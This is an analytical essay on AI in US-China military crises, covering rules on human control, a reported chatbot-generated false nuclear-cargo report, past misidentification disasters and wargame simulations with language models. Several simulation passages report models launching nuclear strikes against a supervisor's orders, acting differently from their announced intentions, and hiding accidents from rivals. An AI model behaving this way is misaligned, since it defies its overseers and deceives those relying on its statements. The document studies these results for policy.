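Sisson and Jiang have proposed narrower rules. Sisson would give humans sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and communications or on strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from an order. Jiang would forbid AI from independently deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

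The rules would still allow a person to order such an attack, and protect the target only from machines that act without orders. This makes them easier to accept, since neither side gives up a weapon. Much depends on how the rules define "start". An officer might send an AI agent into an ordinary military network, and the agent might then find its own way into a nuclear one. The officer started the operation but did not choose that target. A useful rule would have to restrict where the agent may go as well as who launches it, and Shanahan warns that enforcing prohibitions on advanced AI is far harder than assigning it tasks.

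If the red line prevented most accidental intrusions, each remaining intrusion would be more alarming because it would more likely be deliberate. Suppose that without the red line, AI systems would intrude on a rival's nuclear command ten times over some years, five times by accident and five on orders. If the red line cut the accidents to one, five of the remaining six intrusions would be deliberate, and the probability that any given intrusion was ordered would rise from 50 to 83 per cent. This supports Jiang's view that governments also need a hotline for reporting accidents.

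Kahl's proposed pledge, under which a person would have to authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, offers the best trade-off under Feaver's dilemma. Ships and aircraft in peacetime rarely need to fire within seconds, so the pledge would seldom stop them firing when they need to, and it would do a good deal to prevent unauthorised firing. The two sides would have to decide whether automatic guns could still shoot down an incoming missile, and whether ramming and jamming count as uses of weapons. If ramming does not count, the pledge would leave State A free to let its boat steer into the launch.

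### What "meaningful" human control means

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three tests for it in a 2015 primer. First, operators must make informed, conscious decisions. Second, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether an attack is lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing and the operators' training must make control effective. An officer who approves a target in twenty seconds might fail the first two tests. The crew of a well-tested missile-defence system could pass all three without approving individual shots.

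In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons by a set of features, including no human control at any point in the weapon's operation and no way to switch it off. Hardly any navy would want such a weapon, so banning it would prohibit almost nothing. A government could support that ban, declare its commitment to human control, and still deploy boats that choose their own targets.

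Jiang wants a shared definition so that China and the United States cannot use identical language to justify different degrees of autonomy. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, SIPRI, 2025) finds the same gap in nuclear policy. States broadly agree that humans must keep control but have not said which actions this covers, and some may mean a human in the loop while others mean a human on the loop. The two countries even define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. In China the term refers mainly to software for technical systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making.

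Vague wording has some diplomatic value, because Biden and Xi could hardly have agreed on precise wording in 2024. But after an incident, vague wording can let each government sincerely believe that the other has broken a promise.

### Whether a rival could check

Human control is hard to verify because it may be only a setting. An inspector could board State A's boat on Monday and find that it needs human permission for every risky manoeuvre, and the navy could change that setting by radio on Tuesday. A boat that returns fire within a fifth of a second did so without human approval, but a slower response doesn't show that someone approved it, because a programmer can add a delay.

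Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states keep sealed records of every engagement, including what the operator saw and did, and that inspectors be able to open them after a complaint. Such records could expose a false account while revealing little when no one has complained. They would work best for weapons that rarely fire, since inspectors could not examine thousands of engagements a day. Limits on hardware and location are easier to check. State B can see from the shore whether State A's uncrewed boats carry guns or enter an agreed zone, whatever their software does.

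Records of human control would also put State A in a difficult position after the ramming. If it had pledged that a person would approve every dangerous manoeuvre, a log showing an approval would be evidence of an attack, and a log showing none would be evidence that it had broken the pledge. State A would much rather admit to a broken pledge than an attack, and State B, knowing this, might doubt a log that showed no approval.

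## Miscalculation in real incidents

Even a genuine human approval gives little protection if the person who gave it was wrong about the situation. Miscalculation takes three forms: errors about facts, such as what cargo a ship is carrying; errors about why a rival did something; and errors about how the rival will respond. Argentina's military government misjudged Britain's response in 1982, when it invaded the Falkland Islands believing that Britain would not fight to recover them. It knew the facts well enough, including how few British troops were there.

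When one side gets a fact wrong, the other can misjudge its intentions. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship in spring 2026 and found no nuclear components, Beijing would have known that the accusation was false and would have looked for another motive, perhaps an American decision to obstruct Chinese trade during the war with Iran.

### The Chinese ship

Nearly everything known about the case comes from one CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026 and led it to plan to intercept a ship. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and asked a chatbot to assess it. According to Gulf News' *False AI intel on nuclear cargo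 pushed US to brink of clash*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was linked to a nuclear weapons programme.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives a slightly different account, in which the analyst fed the chatbot the mixture of public and classified material. If that is right, the analyst had all the evidence and could have checked the answer against it. If the chatbot retrieved the material itself, the analyst may never have read the intercepts.

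The table follows the finding from the analyst's desk to the cancelled operation.

| Stage | What could have caught the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | Comparing the answer with the manifest and the intercepts | The analyst missed the error |
| The analyst uses AI again to write a standard report | A notice that a chatbot had reached the conclusion | The report looked like any other |
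| The report circulates | A review by a second analyst | Unknown: nobody reviewed it, or a reviewer missed the error |
| Commanders plan the interception | Asking where the claim came from | They treated it as accurate, and aircraft took off |
| Officials re-examine the report shortly before the operation | Tracing the claim to its origin | They found the chatbot's mistake and stopped |

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. It put the finding into a format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out. The format used to be fairly good evidence that a trained person had weighed the sources, because writing such a report took work. A chatbot can now produce one in seconds, whether or not anyone has weighed the sources.

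The last check worked, but no account explains why officials made it. If a second look is routine before any boarding, it will probably catch the next false report, but if officials checked only because one officer had doubts, the next one may get through. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, credits a senior analyst with rereading the report and says the ship was bound for Iran. Neither detail appears in the English-language summaries of CNN's reporting, and The Straits Times says CNN did not specify a destination.

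CNN's sources for the incident are all anonymous, and they did not all confirm the same details. *AI誤判中國船載核武計畫零件！美軍一度要攔截*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the most exact breakdown. Four people said the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another person said aircraft were in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion and includes a guess about how China would have responded.

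Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* notes that CNN could not find out what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The two may not differ much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed which verification steps the false report went through.

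Neither government has confirmed the incident. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately reply to AFP. When a New York Times reporter asked about the case in Beijing on 21 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said he was "not aware" of it (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026*, 2026). Chinese state media did discuss the case. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Feng (2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who blames the American military for putting speed ahead of verification.

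Three days after Guo's answer, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the AI incident channel. 虎嗅网 infers from the timing that the episode led directly to the agreement, but concedes that neither government has connected the two. The timing is weak evidence because officials had been discussing AI risks before CNN published its story. Both governments also had a reason to keep the episode out of the summit, since Washington would have had to admit an embarrassing mistake and Beijing would have had to explain its restraint at home.

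### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive. The leadership needed most of that time, so Petrov had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm.

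Petrov said in later interviews that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellites had entered service before engineers had fixed all their faults, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he put the odds that the warning was real at about fifty-fifty. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

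Petrov's caution deserves more credit than his method. If the same fault had shown three hundred missiles, his best argument would have favoured a real attack. It is also uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and Soviet leaders would probably have wanted radar confirmation too. But US-Soviet relations were very bad that month, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and if Petrov had endorsed the warning, it would have reached leaders who already feared an American surprise attack.

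### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. By the US Navy's estimate, Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the flight correctly. The aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But one operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the airliner. Crew members then told Rogers that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The *Vincennes* radioed warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Rogers fired two missiles, and all 290 people aboard the airliner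 died.

The Navy's investigators thought that the crew, under stress in its first battle, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack it expected. The system's design may also have contributed. The airliner's track number changed, and the old number passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong altitude. David Carlson, the captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, had judged that the airliner was no threat, but his view did not reach Rogers in time.

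The crew of the *Vincennes* made errors about both facts and intentions in quick succession, and Iran's government then called the attack deliberate. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Iran did not retaliate at once, and it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the shooting. Some historians think its leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was entering the war against them. If so, this misreading helped end the war, although nobody could have predicted that result.

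### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies targets and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They trusted the display, as they had been trained to do, and thought the missile was heading for them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had no direct link to its headquarters. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it continued its descent.

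Soon afterwards, an American Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot responded to the threat within moments by hitting the radar with a missile, which injured nobody.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Crews were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution when the system displayed a false ballistic missile track. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that an officer responded by ordering the launchers made ready, and that the battery, still in automatic mode, fired. The precaution depended on everyone involved knowing which mode the computer was in.

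The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged with the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew. If the software had misidentified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so friendly aircraft would have caused nearly a third of its alarms. A crew that had practised against heavy missile attacks would have had little reason to expect so many false alarms.

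### What the four cases have in common

Each case began with a mistaken identification that was plausible in the circumstances: nuclear cargo during a war over Iran, an attacking fighter during a gun battle, and Iraqi missiles when Patriot crews were preparing for them. In each case, somebody had evidence against the false conclusion before the decisive moment.

| Case | Evidence against the conclusion | Who had it |
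|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Only five missiles, and no radar confirmation | Petrov, who had to make the judgement |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing track and a civilian code | Operators on the *Vincennes*, and the captain of the *Sides* |
| Tornado, 2003 | Knowledge of the aircraft's return flight | Other allied units, with no direct link to the battery |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | The chatbot's role in the report | The analyst, and later the officials who traced the claim |

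The outcome depended mainly on whether this evidence reached someone who could stop the action and was willing to use it. The time available mattered less. Petrov and Rogers each had only minutes, but Rogers believed he could lose his ship if he waited, while Petrov was in a bunker and not under fire. No account records how long American commanders had before the planned boarding, but they had time to send up aircraft and assemble teams, so they could easily have phoned the analyst.

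Distance from the raw data also mattered. Rogers heard an altitude that someone else had read out, the Patriot crews saw a symbol, and the commanders in 2026 read a finished report. Petrov knew the warning system's weaknesses well enough to doubt it.

### Testing the human check

As a remedy for dangerous military AI, China's defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). That rule would not have applied to the Chinese ship, because no weapon chose a target and people made every decision that led towards the boarding. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error happened "under direct human supervision". Shanahan warned of this risk with nuclear weapons, where AI could give leaders false confidence in their information even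 while humans keep the final decision.

Human checks had mixed results in the four cases. Petrov rejected a false warning, and officials in 2026 eventually caught a false report. The crew of the *Vincennes* misinterpreted correct data, and the crew that fired at the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. Requiring a human decision would not have changed the outcome of either deadly case, because people made the decision in both.

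A human check works better when the person has evidence that did not come from the machine under review, as Petrov did from ground radar. The person also needs the authority to stop the operation and enough time to do so.

The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to send out reports faster, and that no single set of guidelines governs its use. 聯合新聞網 adds that younger analysts, who know the tools best, are also more likely to trust them uncritically. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire when AI is used in targeting.

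None of this is a reason to remove people, since a fully automatic interception would have gone ahead in 2026. It is more sensible to change the reviewer's task. A well-formatted false report will look right, so instead of judging how a report looks, the reviewer could be required to find the original document behind its most serious claim, which in the case of the ship was the manifest.

### The errors that stay hidden

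Counting known cases is a poor way to measure how well human checks work. The public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s, and about the Chinese ship several months after the event, because someone talked. The *Vincennes* and Patriot cases became known at once because people died. An error that nobody caught and that did no visible harm would not become known in either way. A navy might board a ship, find nothing, let it go and never learn that a chatbot had invented the cargo. Similarly, if an officer wrongly dismissed a real warning but the threat caused no harm, nobody would count the mistake.

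Two invented histories can therefore leave the same public record.

| | Weak check | Strong check |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 40 | 400 |
| Caught by a person | 20 | 380 |
| Caught cases that become public | 2 | 2 |
| Missed by everyone | 20 | 20 |
| Missed cases that kill people and become public | 2 | 2 |
| Share caught | 50% | 95% |

In both histories, the public knows of two errors that were caught and two that killed people. Telling the histories apart would require the total number of false reports. Only the armed forces could supply that number, and they may not have counted.

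The number of false AI findings serious enough to prompt an operation may be large. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the GenAI.mil platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If they entered 30 million, and one in a million led to such a finding, there would have been 30. That rate is a guess, but one of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Measuring the rate would require auditing a random sample of reports, including those that caused no trouble.

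### A false history for the patrol boat

In the invented case, State B could make all three kinds of error within the first hour. An error of fact would occur if a duty officer asked an AI assistant how State A's uncrewed boats had behaved in the past, and the answer listed two earlier rammings that never happened. The analysts would then put the chance of a deliberate ramming at 40 per cent, rather than 20 per cent, before looking at the night's evidence.

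The radar track then raises their estimate to 67 per cent instead of to 43. They have read the radar correctly, but their belief about State A's intention is probably false, and ministers who would have argued over retaliation at 43 per cent agree to retaliate.

After a ramming by one of State A's boats, State B sinks another and expects a protest, since nobody was aboard. But by now State A's engineers have found a steering fault, so its leaders know the ramming was an accident. They see the sinking as an unprovoked attack by a government that would not wait for their explanation, and they send warships, which State B did not foresee.

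The duty officer could have prevented this by asking the assistant for the date and place of each earlier ramming and then calling the coastguard, whose log would have had no entry for either ramming.

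## What wargames and language-model simulations show

Governments have handled few known incidents involving AI, and the records are too thin to show how leaders usually behave in one, so researchers simulate crises. In some simulations, experienced people make the decisions and AI is part of the forces in the scenario. In others, language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the leaders. Press reports often confuse the two, but Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that a wargame between language models provides data on language models, not on the people who would start or avoid a war.

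### Games with human players

Lin-Greenberg's games compared the loss of a drone with the loss of a crew, and RAND's 2020 game gave every side autonomous weapons. The CSIS games of 2023 tested whether it matters how much a government knows about its rival's AI. The 29 players advised the fictional Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. One received an estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple State had military AI but not how much it relied on that AI to make decisions.

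Purple State's moves followed a script that grew more violent each round, whatever the players did. In the opening crisis, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. Informed and uninformed players' choices were about equally severe on average, but informed players chose the mildest options more often (ten times against four) and medium-strength options less often (36 per cent of their choices against 60 per cent).

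Purple State then struck Orange State's bases, killing four Green State advisers, and finally attacked Green State's own satellites, radars and airfields. After that last attack, the informed players chose limited strikes to leave Purple State a way out. The uninformed players hit harder, but still without nuclear weapons, hoping a strong blow would end the fighting. This difference was statistically significant. The groups did not differ in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

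The result suggests that secrecy about military AI could make a rival's response harsher once fighting has begun, but the evidence is fragile. CSIS compared the groups in at least six ways, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time even if the groups did not really differ. The members of each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive player could have influenced several others.

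The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has run games about an AI weapon that fails. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) lists players from government, the armed forces, industry and academia. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 214 participants in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president as many small Chinese militia vessels confronted a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew, and asked each team to recommend rules for using it. In the next move the president used the weapon regardless of the advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

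China's attitude had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. If 24 teams heard that the weapon was accurate and 24 heard that it was not, the game could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more in the share of teams choosing "yes" on a yes-or-no question. Accuracy could easily have had a smaller effect.

Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes taking part in a Hoover wargame in autumn 2025. American congressional staff and China specialists played China's military leadership and had to decide whether to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The hub had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group insisted that a person approve each shot, and none changed its mind as the crisis worsened. In the script, the hub then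 malfunctioned and killed American personnel anyway.

This is some evidence against the fear that people under pressure will quickly hand control to machines, though it comes from Washington professionals guessing at what Chinese generals would do. Both Hoover games also put the players on the side whose weapon had failed, so they show how State A's ministers might behave after the ramming but provide little evidence about State B's.

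### The first simulations with language models

A 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues drew public attention to how language models behave in crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each simulation, a single model played the leaders of all eight invented nations for fourteen simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day every nation chose from 27 actions, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, its unrefined version GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and ran each simulation ten times.

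All five models escalated at first, and none reduced the overall level of conflict by the end. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive and the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and in which models that reasoned better were no safer.

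The scoring scale makes such averages hard to interpret. An offer of peace talks scores −2 and a nuclear strike scores 60, so thirty offers offset one strike. Ten runs that each score 6 for routine posturing have the same average as nine runs that score 0 and one that scores 60 for a single nuclear strike, though a government would see the two sets of runs as very different.

These studies had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues gave the Hoover scenario to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and asked each model to simulate teams of human experts. They then compared how often the simulated and real teams chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the humans on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the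 AI weapon to select targets.

The simulated experts hardly argued, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities than when it left them out, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation with China.

Language models are not always more hawkish than people. In a Taiwan Strait game at George Mason University, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human players consistently raised the stakes and signalled that they would confront China, while the AI council played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

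### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the most detailed simulation so far, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. It set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

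On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty available actions, adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranged from complete surrender to a full nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number up to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

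In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (one aimed at forces on the battlefield), and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened strategic strikes. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that a simulated accident escalated to full nuclear war.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
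|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Actions that matched its announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Actions that went further than announced | 18% | 24% | 10% |
| Actions that stopped short of the announcement | 11% | 26% | 15% |
| Wins over other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins over other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
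| Average action level, no deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action level, with a deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |

At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at the middle levels, where nuclear use began, it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Its rivals could see this record but did not adjust. At every level, Gemini sometimes went further than it announced and sometimes not as far, so its announcements gave little indication of what it would do.

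GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that it would hold back, and they exploited this. Schelling and Fearon mostly discuss the reverse problem, in which leaders struggle to make their threats believable.

Threats seldom worked. Of the 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") that Payne counted, only 27 per cent preceded a less aggressive move by the other side. Opponents de-escalated a quarter of the time after any nuclear-level action, including an alert, and 14 or 18 per cent of the time after actual nuclear use, depending on which of Payne's two counts is used. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as calling the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

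Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other two models. It used nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. In one game it held back for eighteen turns and then, one turn before the end, ordered multiple nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The accident rule turned the order into a full nuclear attack. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive.

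The accident rule is the part of the simulation closest to the patrol-boat case. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with something more severe. Only that model knew the change was an accident. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. Although their instructions included a suggestion to consider telling the rival, no model ever did. Some planned to benefit from looking reckless, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

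The models in Payne's simulation could offer only words, with no logs, inspectors or compensation to support them. Admitting an accident might therefore have achieved very little, just as a bare denial barely lowers State B's suspicion in the patrol-boat case. For this reason, the simulation does not show that an AI adviser would tell State A to keep quiet about a steering fault.

### How far the set-up decides the result

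Payne's rules reward escalation. Each turn, territory shifts towards whichever side chose the more violent action, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points wins outright. Heavy fighting wears down both armies, but a leader who destroys a city faces no protests, famine or loss of allies. A model that inferred how territory moved would have had good reason to escalate, and a concession would have lost territory and gained nothing. The absence of concessions may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to the models.

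The deadline result has a similar weakness. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, and some of these also encouraged nuclear use in other ways. In one, Payne told the model that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that, with national annihilation as the alternative, "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games against another model over mineral rights, where neither side faced destruction. But in those games the effect of the deadline was harder to separate from the rule that whoever held more territory on the last turn took everything.

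Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports that Payne did not use the companies' top-tier models. Newer versions have since replaced the ones he used. He accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding.

In September 2026, the wargame designers League and Dawson reported a result that did not fit Payne's. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In a third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the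 game went nuclear.

Panda and Reddie blame the models' escalation on their training texts, which contain much Cold War writing on threats and little on calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the objectives that designers set. The remedies differ because a ministry can quickly rewrite an objective but cannot retrain a commercial model. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot settle the question. Both explanations could be partly right, because a model may draw on the hawkish texts mainly when someone tells it to win.

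Elbaum and Panter had already shown that small changes strongly affect the outcome. They repeated the peaceful opening from Rivera's study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. In some versions they lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. In others they added fewer than fifty words to the instructions, which were about 1,800 words long.

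| Change to the set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions fell to zero with the last instruction. The unaltered model had averaged 0.08 per nation per run, or about six across eight nations and ten runs. A single bad run could have produced all of them, so the fall in the average score is better evidence of the instruction's effect than the disappearance of nuclear strikes.

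Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that an operator can make a model less escalatory by changing a few dozen words of its prompt. But this leaves much depending on the operator, since one who is in a hurry or wants a forceful answer can change those words too. A low temperature makes a model more predictable, which helps only if its most likely answer is sensible. The study did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so it cannot distinguish wise restraint from the kind that made GPT-5.2 lose every open-ended game against another model.

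### What makes a model recommend war

Long simulations make it difficult to find the cause of any one decision. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a simpler method. He described five hypothetical wars, modelled on conflicts of this century, and asked GPT-4o-mini to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion within a month. Seven facts about each war could take a high or a low value, giving 128 combinations. He ran each combination 100 times in each scenario, for a total of 64,000 answers.

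The average score was 35. The table gives the average change when one fact moved from its low to its high value.

| Fact | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Strong public support at home | +25.6 |
| High chance of quick victory | +22.9 |
| Opportunity about to close | +1.1 |
| Many civilian deaths in the invaded country | −5.7 |
| Severe economic damage | −6.5 |
| Many deaths among the invader's troops | −7.6 |
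| Universal condemnation abroad | −8.9 |

Public support and the odds of victory together added about 48 points to the model's score, while the four drawbacks removed about 29. The closing opportunity, the only fact about timing, had almost no effect. But when Chupilkin tried one scenario on four other models, a closing opportunity added 19 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

Chupilkin describes the results as remarkably consistent across models, and four of the five did give higher scores when public support or the odds of victory were higher. But average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that gap would matter far more than the shared pattern to a government choosing an adviser. The wording is also a problem, because every scenario ends by asking whether to invade Country B, even the one in which Country B is an ally that has asked for protection. That scenario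 received the highest average score, and it is unclear how the models interpreted the question.

### Advice instead of command

One objection to these simulations is that no government intends to let a chatbot command its forces, as Payne himself says. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate a nuclear launch, and that the danger is that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed will make people more likely to choose war.

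Armed forces already use language models for analysis and advice. Keating reports that, according to US officials, the US military used Claude widely during the bombing of Iran. He also reports that the commander of US forces in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions. Elbaum and Panter describe tools under development to help senior officials plan for scenarios and draw up courses of action.

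In that role a model influences the decision through the options it lists. Suppose State B's defence minister asks an assistant for three possible responses to the ramming and, like many busy people, tends to pick the middle one. If the list is "protest, demand the boat's log, sink a patrol boat", the minister demands the log. If it is "demand the boat's log, sink a patrol boat, strike the naval base", the minister sinks a boat. A human makes the decision in both cases, and neither list contains a false statement. Bias in the choice of options can't be traced to a source, unlike the chatbot's factual error that led to the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

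An office could check for such a lean by giving the same incident to several models, or to one model under several wordings, and comparing the lists. It could also require every list to include waiting and asking for evidence as options. Either precaution would take little effort, and because the models in these studies differ so widely, relying on a single model without any comparison seems careless.

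AI models have also begun to play the part of real rival states in exercises for officials. In July 2026, members of the US Congress played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan against an AI agent that played the Chinese government. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the agent as trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An agent more aggressive than China's leaders could lead legislators to expect attacks that those leaders would not order, and one that is too cautious could lead them to take unwarranted risks.

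### Claims about timing and signalling

The experiments bear unevenly on the claims that strategists make about incidents involving AI.

| Claim | Evidence from the experiments | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will escalate faster than people can intervene | None: the games proceed in turns | Any interaction in real time |
| Leaders with less time will escalate more | Payne's GPT-5.2 escalated near a deadline; Chupilkin's main model barely reacted to a closing opportunity | Giving some human players fewer minutes than others |
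| Not knowing a rival's AI leads to harsher responses | CSIS's uninformed players hit harder in the last round | Whether disclosure by a rival would be believed |
| Rivals will mistake accidents for attacks | Payne's models did | How human players on the injured side react |
| Cheap statements persuade little | Most threats in Payne's games failed | Whether costly signals, such as handing over records, work better |

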